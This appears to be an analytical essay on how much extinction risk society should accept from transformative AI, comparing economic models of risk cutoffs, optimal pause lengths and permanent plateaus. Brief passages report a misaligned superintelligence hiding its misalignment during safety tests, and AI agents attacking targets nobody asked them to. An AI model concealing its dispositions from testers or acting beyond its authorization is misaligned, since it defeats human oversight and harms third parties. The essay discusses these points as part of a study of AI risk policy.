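In Jones's simplest model, society runs a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent chance of extinction. The best policy is to stop when the value of a year of life reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10. With logarithmic welfare, that takes 40 years, and the total chance of extinction is one in three. With a curvature of 2, it takes four and a half years, and the chance is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the ratio falls to 5. The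 value of a year of life is already 6, so society should never switch the AI on.

This model assumes that incomes don't grow without the AI. If they instead grew at 3 percent a year on the plateau, the AI would add only seven percentage points to annual growth, so as a rough correction the stopping value drops from 10 to 7. The accepted risk then falls from 33 to about 13 percent with logarithmic welfare, and from 4 to about 2 percent at curvature 2.

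Poorer people have more to gain from AI. At curvature 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. That person would want the AI switched on at a yearly risk of 2 percent, while the average American would refuse. Jones also worries that entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than most people do. Both groups would want the AI switched on, for very different reasons, but only the poor would give up badly needed income on a plateau.

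### Jones's formula for the risk cutoff

Jones's fuller model treats catastrophe as a single gamble, taken at the moment society adopts the AI. Total welfare is the discounted sum over everyone alive at each date. Let *g* be the growth rate of consumption, *m* the yearly death rate, and *r* the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate. Per person alive at the start, total welfare is

*W* = *ū* / (*r* + *m*) − 1 / [(*γ* − 1) × (*r* + *m* + (*γ* − 1) × *g*)]

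The first term is what people would get if they were infinitely rich from the start. The second subtracts what they lose by having only finite consumption, a loss that shrinks faster when growth is faster. With extinction at zero, the general formula for the risk cutoff reduces to

*p*\* = 1 − *W*(without AI) / *W*(with AI)

Jones assumes that without AI, growth would be 2 percent and the death rate 1 percent, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. He sets *r* at 1 percent. The cutoffs in the table come from his 2023 working paper. *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the revised version he later published in a journal, uses a different welfare function.

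| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, a planner would accept only a small risk of extinction for faster growth alone, and would accept little more even if everyone became infinitely rich immediately. But if welfare is exactly logarithmic (a curvature of 1), infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing, and says that much of economics uses a curvature above 1 for the same reason.

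Longer lives raise the cutoff much more than higher incomes do, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both give people more years of life. Some of the effect comes from a larger population. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so halving the death rate leaves more people alive in every later year, and their welfare counts in the total.

For this reason, caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones lowers *r* from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the cutoff for infinite consumption at curvature 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does nothing for health. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent.

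One weakness of the formula is that it holds *ū* fixed. In 1700, even the richest person could not buy antibiotics, and transformative AI might create new goods that raise the best possible life, not just make existing goods cheaper. If a successful launch raised *ū* from 7 to 8, the cutoff would rise from 29 to 38 percent. New kinds of goods could therefore justify more risk than any amount of extra income alone, though nobody knows how large this effect would be.

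### The cutoff against a plateau that keeps improving

Jones's alternative to transformative AI is a world that gets no benefit from AI at all. As an illustration, suppose instead that the alternative is a plateau that grows at 3 percent a year and gets half of the reduction in deaths, so its death rate falls to 0.75 percent. At curvature 2, the welfare formula becomes

*W* = 7 / (0.01 + *m*) − 1 / (0.01 + *m* + *g*)

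If transformative AI brings 10 percent growth and a death rate of 0.5 percent, this gives 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458. The value is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325, for Jones's world without AI and 7/0.0175 − 1/0.0475, or about 379, for the plateau. The cutoff is 1 − 379/458, or about 17 percent, compared with 29 percent in Jones's original case. The same plateau lowers the cutoff from 57 to 46 percent with nearly logarithmic welfare, and from 26.5 to 15 percent at curvature 3.

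Changing one assumption at a time separates the effects of income and health.

| Growth on the plateau | Death rate on the plateau | Welfare | Cutoff at curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 325 | 29% |
| 3% | 1% | 330 | 28% |
| 2% | 0.75% | 373 | 18% |
| 3% | 0.75% | 379 | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 444 | 3% |

Nearly all of the fall comes from the lower death rate. An extra percentage point of growth moves the cutoff by about one percentage point, even though the formula extends that growth forever and most forecasts expect less from existing AI. In the last row, people on the plateau live as long as people in the world with transformative AI and lose only income. Avoiding a 3 percent risk of extinction would make up for that loss.

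Half of the mortality gain would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 133, which is a lot to expect from medicine on a plateau. If existing AI and ordinary research added ten years instead, the cutoff would be about 24 percent. The main uncertainty in the 17 percent figure is therefore how many deaths such medicine could prevent.

### Why Growiec and Prettner accept far less risk

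Growiec and Prettner use almost the same welfare formula but reach much stricter results. They compare transformative AI with a "more of the same" world that grows at 1.75 percent a year. With a discount rate of 3 percent and AI growth of 30 percent, their planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction of up to 45 percent if welfare is logarithmic, 0.28 percent at a curvature of 1.5, and about 0.001 percent at 2. (Their text gives 0.0028 percent for a curvature of 1.5, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.) At a curvature of 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty, because the welfare from success is infinite.

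The tiny numbers come mostly from how Growiec and Prettner value life. Jones fits the welfare formula to the price people put on a year of life, but Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero at a minimum level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Someone who spends $47,000 a year would have to drop to a dollar a year before life was no better than death. At curvature 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. Putting Jones's value into Growiec and Prettner's example raises the cutoff from 0.001 percent to about 8 percent at curvature 2, and from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent at curvature 1.5.

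Their results are therefore poor evidence that almost no risk is acceptable. They also leave out any gain in health or lifespan, which is the main reason Jones's planner would accept a large risk. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the choice, and think such people are unusually willing to take risks, which is a realistic worry.

### Paying for safety out of income

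A society could develop transformative AI and spend part of its income on making it safer, instead of giving it up. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much would be worth spending. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent, though he does not claim this was the right amount.

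The best level of spending also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 percent of its output every year for a decade, or more than a year and a half of output in total, to lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This result counts only the interests of people alive today. If society also gives weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the best share rises to 29.5 percent.

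Jones then varies the assumptions in ten million simulations. The best share of output to spend on safety averages 8.1 percent, but in a third of the runs it is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Jones made up most of the ranges himself, and nobody has measured how much each dollar reduces the risk. If safety spending works well, the case for a plateau is weaker, because people can avoid much of the risk without giving up growth. If it works badly, giving up growth may be the only way to avoid the risk, although a temporary plateau might leave time to find better methods.

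### Is extinction worse than the same number of deaths?

All of Jones's cutoffs treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones's slides for a July 2025 talk treat death from cancer and death from AI alike, so only a person's total risk of dying matters. That is correct for someone who cares only about their own survival. Many people would still say that extinction is far worse, since it also leaves no one to carry on the families, languages and projects of the dead.

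Growiec and Prettner (2025) model this objection in *The Paradox of Doom*. A selfish person discounts the future by the sum of two yearly risks, their own death and human extinction, and has no reason to distinguish between them. A family that cares about its descendants can replace its dead with new births. If births exactly balance deaths, the family discounts the future only by the risk of extinction.

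Jones's fuller model counts future generations but assumes the population cannot recover from a disaster. Because births are proportional to the number of people alive, killing a tenth of humanity makes every later generation a tenth smaller. The expected loss is the same as from a 10 percent chance of extinction. Real populations can regrow after wars and plagues, which makes the loss from a partial disaster smaller than the model implies.

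Jones concedes at the end of his 2023 paper that many people see the two risks as different, and that treating them differently could lower the cutoffs. If extinction were twice as great a loss as in his formula, every cutoff would halve, and the 17 percent cutoff for the improving plateau would drop to about 9 percent.

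## When a temporary plateau is worth its cost

The cutoffs so far mostly compare transformative AI now with a plateau that never ends. If the plateau is temporary, people have to decide how long to wait before attempting transformative AI. Extra income alone justifies little risk, so the answer depends mostly on how fast people die during the wait and how fast the danger falls.

### The stopping rule

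Let *p* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, and suppose that safety research lowers it at a steady rate *k* a year. People die at a rate *m* a year. Each year of waiting costs a person about *m* × (1 − *p*), the chance of dying first and missing a launch that would have succeeded. It gains about *k* × *p*, the amount by which the risk falls. Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens when

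*p* = *m* / (*m* + *k*)

Bostrom also counts the years people live on the plateau and the low death rate *m*₁ that follows a success. The best moment to launch is then when

*p* = (*m* − *m*₁) / (*m* + *k*)

For example, with his death rates of 1/40 before a launch and 1/1,400 after it, and a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is about 8.7 years if the risk falls by 5 percent a year. The risk at launch is then about 32 percent. Waiting raises the average remaining life from 700 years to 770, even though about a fifth of people in the model die before the launch. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, it is best to launch as soon as the risk is no higher than 69 percent. The starting risk is already below that, so it is best not to wait.

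Launching now gives a person a 50 percent chance of reaching the long life. Waiting a year raises that chance to 51.1 percent at the faster rate of safety progress, because the lower risk more than makes up for the chance of dying in the meantime, but reduces it to 49.3 percent at the slower rate. With no safety progress, the launch point becomes a 97 percent risk, the cutoff from Bostrom's go/no-go model. In that case people should launch either at once or never, so a temporary plateau has no benefit.

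The table applies the same formula to other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk (*k*) | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 26 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.7 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.3 years | 9.5 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 11% | 3.1 years | 7.7 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 4.6% | 2.9 years | 4.8 years | 5.9 years |

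Bostrom finds long waits worthwhile only where the starting risk is very high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Very fast progress shortens the wait because the safety work is soon done, while very slow progress can shorten it because waiting achieves too little.

These waits are probably too short, because the model's death rate is too high in the first years. A constant death rate of 1/40 gives an average of 40 remaining years, but it means that 2.5 percent of people die every year. The actual figure is about 0.76 percent, or 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. If the death rate stayed at 0.76 percent, the best wait in the main example would be about 29 years instead of 8.7. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the best wait is somewhere between those two figures. Bostrom's other timing models also start from 1/40 and have the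 same bias towards launching early.

### The same rule for humanity as a whole

Binder published a rule of this kind in 2021, as Bostrom acknowledges, but applied it to the survival of humanity. The danger of waiting is then that something else wipes out humanity first, and the yearly chance of that is far smaller than the chance that any one person dies. Suppose that chance is 0.1 percent a year and the risk from AI again falls by 5 percent a year. It is best to launch when the risk from AI reaches about 2 percent, which takes 65 years from a starting risk of 50 percent.

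Two people who agree on every fact about AI can disagree by half a century about how long a plateau should last, because one counts the deaths of people alive today and the other counts only human extinction.

Binder also saw a danger in leaders who care mostly about their own survival or their country's. For example, a government that fears nuclear attack might estimate that danger at 1 percent a year. It would then wait 22 years and launch advanced AI at a 17 percent risk of catastrophe. Better safety methods can do harm if they lower the AI risk just enough to persuade such a government to launch.

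### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

In the basic timing model, discounting and risk aversion lengthen the best wait, and a better life after success shortens it. All three also change the go/no-go cutoff. The table applies his formulas to the main example, where the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
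| No discounting | 8.7 years | 32% |
| 3 percent discount rate | 15 years | 23% |
| 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good after success | 5.6 years | 38% |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion | About 9 years | 32% |

If life after success were ten times as good, the best wait would shrink to under three months. But however good that life might be, nobody in this example should launch at a risk above 52 percent, because above that level waiting increases the chance of success more quickly than death and impatience reduce its value.

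Risk aversion also slightly changes the result for a plateau without safety progress. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, the best wait is still between one and two years even if the risk does not fall. People gain by securing a few years of life before they risk the rest. The benefit is small and depends on a formula that values the first few years very highly.

### When a pause buys the most safety

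The analysis so far has assumed that risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks the rate will depend on which systems researchers can study. Before superintelligence can be built, they can study only weaker systems and develop methods that might carry over. Once a capable enough system exists but is not yet widely deployed, they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes progress would then be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, slower for several years, and very slow after that.

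Under these assumptions, the best pause usually comes after the dangerous system exists and lasts from a few months to a few years. The stopping rule explains why it ends there. If progress drops to 5 percent a year once the easy gains are over, further waiting is worthwhile only if the remaining risk is above 32 percent. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in several of his scenarios the best course includes speeding up development so that researchers reach the productive period sooner.

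This counts against a plateau at the level of late 2026, when researchers would not yet have the systems that matter most. But Bostrom chose the rates of progress himself, and a pause at the last moment requires developers to recognise that moment and stop.

Testing could help developers decide when to launch. In another of his models, the new system's risk is unknown. It could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, each equally likely, for an average of 50. The system's chance of failing a test equals its true risk. If the first test came immediately, a pass would lower the expected risk to about 20 percent and a failure would raise it to about 80. Developers can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which is better than fixing the length of the pause in advance.

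The model assumes that a dangerous system doesn't hide its danger during safety tests. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably know enough about its situation to hide its misalignment. A system that behaved well only during tests would pass them however dangerous it was, and developers who relied on the results would launch it too soon.

### If death rates change during the wait

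If medicine on the plateau added ten years to the average remaining life, the best wait in the main example would grow from 8.7 to about 12 years. A breakthrough against ageing would lengthen it far more. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year wait would then carry about as much risk of death as 9.5 years do now, because five of those years would be at today's rate and 45 at a tenth of it.

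He considers such a breakthrough unlikely in the short run. A LessWrong reader criticized him for calculating how it would change the best launch date without estimating its probability. The criticism is fair, because even a modest chance of one within a few decades is a reason to wait longer.

Death rates could also rise if AI makes wars or biological attacks more likely. If death rates doubled, the best wait in the main example would fall to less than four months. The effect is much smaller in Bostrom's model with changing rates of safety progress, because the best pauses in that model are already short. He expects any sudden change around the arrival of very advanced AI would more likely be for the worse, since new weapons can spread faster than new treatments.

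Waiting also harms some people more than others. In the main example, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom argues that society should give extra weight to people who are badly off, and that this favours an earlier launch because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

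He rejects the opposite view, that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would favour a much later launch. He does so partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they evidently still valued their time.

### How much safety a year of research buys

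All these results depend on *k*, whose value nobody knows. Gan builds a model around this problem. It covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that, in one worked example, gives a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during this period.

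In Gan's scenario, a laboratory normally spends half its computing power on making AI more capable and 5 percent on safety. He studies an alternative in which the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's delay the laboratory can match that pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It spends the rest on safety throughout development.

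This plan lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research is roughly 30 percent less productive than Gan's central assumption. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. At the central assumption, the version of the plan with the smallest loss to customers needs only seven and a half months of safety research at the start, and customers lose about 4 percent of five-year value.

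The results become much worse if safety research is even weaker. Gan's regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 1 percent and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months. Without protection, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months of the laboratory's full effort, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were half as productive, the work would take 34 months, and no plan could keep both promises.

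If the risk fell by 5 percent a year, as in the main example, lowering it from 75 percent to 8 percent would take about 45 years. In Gan's scenario it takes at most one extra year. Some of the difference comes from moving a whole laboratory's computing power into safety, which a plateau would not do by itself. The rest comes from the assumed productivity of safety research. Gan says that nobody has measured how much a month of this research reduces the danger, so his 8 percent illustrates what a well-used pause could achieve and is not a forecast.

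A regulator can also adjust the pace as evidence comes in. People learn about a technology by using it more widely, which may do permanent damage, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo show in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) that the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how far a developer may advance in each period, and the cap changes with new information. It works even if the regulator does not know what the developer knows or how much the developer cares about harm to others.

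In the model, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given its evidence. The company captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm than society does, so it is normally more eager to advance. A company that stays below the cap has probably learned something worrying, and its caution helps everyone. When the technology can take only a limited number of levels, this is also the only rule that offers the same guarantee and that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway.

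A temporary plateau is a speed limit of zero. In the model, this can be justified when the evidence is bad enough, but raising the limit is better when the evidence improves. The model does not include rival countries or companies that ignore the limit. In an extension, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that harms become harder to fix as a technology grows, whereas Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the most powerful systems exist. If Koh and Sanguanmoo are right about AI, an early pause is worth more than Bostrom's models imply.

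### The dispute over pacing in 2026

How fast safety can improve became a practical question in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI development. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone well, so studying them would have taught researchers little about more dangerous systems. He calls today's models a gold mine for such research. He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

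This answers part of Bostrom's case against early pauses. If today's systems already resemble the dangerous ones closely enough, the productive period for safety research has begun. Amodei's estimate that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk is based on judgment rather than measurement. He has seen the evidence inside a leading laboratory, but he also runs a company that sells these models.

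Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies gain time by waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Amodei still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He also objects to treating the danger as a roll of dice with fixed odds, since developers can change the odds by how they build AI.

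The proposed wait would delay superintelligence by much less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a 37-day delay from Anthropic's 14-day version if companies applied it. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

If two extra years would halve the risk, a delay of 126 days would lower it by only about 11 percent, for instance from 20 percent to 18. That reduction is still worth having, and the agency in charge could lengthen the waiting period, as Amodei suggests. But a 126-day delay would achieve much less than he hopes to achieve with an extra year or two.

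Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's answer in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimating that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock use the same group's model, so their similar result is not independent confirmation. Lifland welcomes the proposal but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail, he wants it to resume research as slowly as it can without losing to China.

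Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how quickly safety research can succeed, and with Bostrom about how much risk to accept at launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 20 percent a year, the stopping rule leads to a launch in less than eight years, at 11 percent risk. Getting down to 1 percent would take almost 20 years. Someone who wants the risk to be very small therefore needs a long plateau even when safety research goes fairly well.

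Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, makes a more general case for being able to stop. If developers need more time than they have to make the next system safe, humanity may not survive. AI systems might do most of the safety research, but they would need time too. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a wiser civilisation would probably slow down a good deal despite what people alive today would lose. At the least, he wants governments and companies to build the means to stop in case stronger evidence of danger appears. This argument does not depend on knowing *k* in advance, and even people who expect no need for a pause have a reason to prepare for one.

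Carlsmith is less confident that a pause would work in practice. Governments can track large computing centres much more easily than new ideas for better algorithms. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes control becomes more dangerous, which may limit how long a pause can last. Ending a temporary plateau also requires someone to continue the safety research, judge when the next step is safe and allow it. He thinks that several countries would find this hard to do together without sharing sensitive technology.

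A badly run pause could even raise the risk. Bostrom warns that development might move to secret or military projects, or that chips and algorithms might keep improving until AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. A pause might also become permanent. He therefore expects the fewest side effects from a pause by the leading developer, since that pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, so such a pause could achieve only a small part of what Lifland wants.

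### Objections to Bostrom's framing

In the harshest criticism of Bostrom's paper, Häggström finds it strange that a philosopher known for defending the interests of future generations should now count only people alive today. He expects readers to take the paper as support for building superintelligence quickly, and he accuses Bostrom of preparing an easy answer to anyone who objects, namely that the paper only works out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are also responsible for which questions they answer first, since Bostrom's promised paper on future generations may come too late.

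Several readers on LessWrong agreed. One argued that the conclusion follows directly from the assumptions, since if only the present generation matters and only AI can make it live for centuries, it should obviously take large risks. Bostrom replied that he would not defend this moral view as correct overall, and that he wants to study one part of a complicated moral question at a time. He asked whether his earlier papers, which focus on the far future, deserved the same criticism, and pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

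His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. That seems right, and it matters a good deal for the result, because people who care much less about the future than about themselves can still want a much longer plateau. Another reader changed Bostrom's model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the main example, this lengthens the wait from 8.7 to about 22 years and lowers the risk at launch from 32 to 17 percent.

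Bostrom does allow for people who care about others. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. But as Häggström notes, this approach includes only people who are already alive. It also leaves out wishes unrelated to length of life, such as wanting humanity to continue or wanting to live in a world one understands.

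Other readers defended the focus on existing people. Some altruists sincerely believe that helping people who are alive matters more than bringing others into existence, and calling this view selfish misrepresents them. These altruists could still reject Bostrom's figures, because his model treats death as the worst possible outcome. One reader feared that a few powerful people might use AI to dominate everyone else forever. If failed launches were on average as bad as a successful one is good, the launch point in the main example would halve to 16 percent, and the best wait would grow to about 23 years.

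## The loss if the plateau never ends

People who care as much about future generations as about themselves can accept a very long plateau if it eventually ends, but they can rank a permanent one almost as low as human extinction. Both conclusions fall under longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is among the most important things people alive today can do.

### Why even a very long delay costs little

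In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many possible lives are lost while humanity stays on Earth and most starlight goes unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion (10^13) possible lives. Bostrom also estimated the loss if people could be simulated on computers. A star could power about 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 simulated people. The loss would then be about 10^29 lives a second.

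Bostrom concludes that, even given numbers like these, safety matters far more than the speed of technological progress, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change the timing only by years or decades. If the resources last a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a delay of ten million years loses 1 percent of the total, which is also the average loss from one extra percentage point of existential risk. The break-even delay is longer if the future lasts several billion years, so Bostrom puts it at over ten million years.

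Suppose that going ahead with transformative AI now carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that waiting would lower it to 5 percent. On the same assumptions, it would be worth waiting up to about 158 million years for the safer attempt. A 50-year pause would forgo only one twenty-millionth of the future. The best wait in Bostrom's 2026 models is usually much shorter because they include the people who die during the delay but not the generations who might follow.

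### When a plateau is an existential catastrophe

All of this assumes that humanity eventually spreads into space. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand, although Bostrom's paper is about the loss from expanding late. The entry suggests calling the loss from failing to expand "astronomical stakes" instead. A plateau that keeps humanity on Earth forever is a failure to expand, even if it happens slowly.

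Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk covers a permanent plateau, because it includes outcomes other than extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he listed permanent stagnation beside extinction as a kind of existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. One form is plateauing, where progress levels off far below that point.

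In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. Ord counts a world that permanently gives up technological progress as such a dystopia, because natural disasters would eventually destroy it. Ord's definition and Bostrom's can differ on a society that stays free to restart AI development but never does. That society never reaches Bostrom's technological maturity, but it has arguably kept its potential.

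The argument that a permanent plateau is nearly as bad as extinction rests on how small a share of the possible future a plateau would achieve. Suppose ten billion people at a time live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as people do today, until an asteroid or a supervolcano kills them. That makes ten trillion (10^13) lives. On Bostrom's lower estimate, a settled supercluster would add more than that every second, and about 10^30 over a billion years. If success is worth 1 and extinction 0, this plateau is worth 10^−17. Ten trillion decent lives are far better than none, but the plateau still loses almost exactly as much of the possible future as extinction does.

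If the plateau never ends, *V* is almost equal to *C* in the formula for the risk cutoff, so the cutoff is practically 100 percent. Even a launch with a 99 percent chance of killing everyone would have an expected value of 10^28 lives, a thousand trillion times the value of the plateau. So someone who would wait ten million years to avoid a 1 percent risk on this view would also accept a 99 percent risk to avoid a permanent halt.

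### The chance of never restarting

Anyone who stops AI development has to choose before knowing whether the plateau will be temporary or permanent. Let *p* be the risk of going ahead now, *p*′ the risk of a later attempt, *h* the chance of catastrophe during the wait, and *q* the chance that development never restarts. Suppose success is worth 1, and extinction and a permanent plateau are both worth 0. Going ahead is then worth 1 − *p*, and stopping first is worth

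(1 − *q*) × (1 − *h*) × (1 − *p*′)

Stopping is the better choice when

*q* < 1 − (1 − *p*) / [(1 − *h*) × (1 − *p*′)]

If *p* is 20 percent, *p*′ is 5 percent and *h* is 2 percent, going ahead is worth 0.80. A pause that is certain to end is worth 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.931. Pausing is therefore better only if *q* is below 1 − 0.80/0.931, or about 14 percent. Pausing is worth 0.84 if the chance that the pause never ends is 10 percent, and 0.74 if that chance is 20 percent.

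The limit depends heavily on how dangerous a launch would be now. The table keeps *h* at 2 percent.

| Risk of going ahead now | Limit on *q* if waiting halves the risk | Limit on *q* if waiting cuts it to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 9.3% | 14% |
| 50% | 32% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 87% |

Someone who puts the present risk at 90 percent should support a halt even if it is more likely than not to be permanent, while someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should reject a halt that has a 2 percent chance of being permanent.

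A halt can be worthwhile even if it lasts a long time. Suppose development has the same small chance of restarting every year, and some other catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance of striking each year until then. With *p* and *p*′ as before, stopping is better if a restart is at least 5.3 times as likely each year as a catastrophe. The chance of a restart must therefore be at least 0.53 percent a year, which means an average wait of at most about 190 years.

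The problem is worse if a halt can become permanent over time. For a starting risk of 50 percent, Binder's rule for the survival of humanity gave a best wait of 65 years. A chance of permanence has the same effect in that rule as an extra chance of extinction. If each year brought a 1 percent chance that the halt became permanent, the best wait would fall to about 20 years, and the risk at launch would rise from 2 to 18 percent.

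### Would a halted field start again?

Past bans offer only rough guidance on the size of *q*. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), sees a considerable chance that society would in practice impose an indefinite ban. He compares it with the bans on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes, which may last until nobody can enforce them. These cases suggest that societies can leave a technology alone for a long time. But human cloning has little commercial or military use, while a country that gives up advanced AI may give up a great deal of income and military power, so the pressure to lift an AI ban would probably be much stronger.

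Bostrom worries that a pause presented as brief could become a "permaban" without anyone intending it. Leaders could postpone a launch each time the date arrived, much as people who have decided to swim often balk at the cold water. Delay could be endless even if everyone is consistent, because leaders who are neither very old nor very ill may prefer to wait a few decades, and their successors may then have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, so he is more concerned about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

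How a halt begins affects how likely it is to end. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long than a pause by the leading company, especially if the moratorium results from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence. A tightly enforced global ban is even more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. The pauses most likely to end are also the shortest, so they leave less time to reduce the danger. If a pause of a few months lowered the risk only from 20 to 19 percent, it would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 1.2 percent.

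Carlsmith notes that a treaty would be easier to design if countries first agreed on a halt and decided later how to approve further steps. But they would then have no agreed way to end the halt.

Supporters of a global pause disagree about whether it should end. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a pause that would ideally last decades, during which people would either research safety and ways to make humans more intelligent, or "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Because the research would prepare for a restart and fortification would make one less likely, the same treaty could have a low *q* or a very high one, depending on which group prevailed.

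Belrose (2023) argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny to an unacceptable level. She regards such a tyranny as an existential risk, so it belongs in *h*. If this risk raised *h* from 2 to 10 percent, the limit on *q* in the main example would fall from 14 to about 6 percent.

AI development might also fail to restart after a halt because the funding has gone. The LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and to the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest, and leave only Moore's law to drive progress.

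The warning about investors is plausible, but it is a better reason to fear a long delay than a permanent one. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $100 million in about 17 years. Many more companies and governments could then afford it. The plateau would be permanent only if the slump also stopped progress in chips.

Cheaper computing could also end a ban against its supporters' wishes. Bostrom imagines a pause that lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware and governments can no longer control it. That possibility lowers *q*, but a launch then might be more dangerous than one today. If *p*′ is higher than *p*, stopping is worse than launching now, even if a restart is certain.

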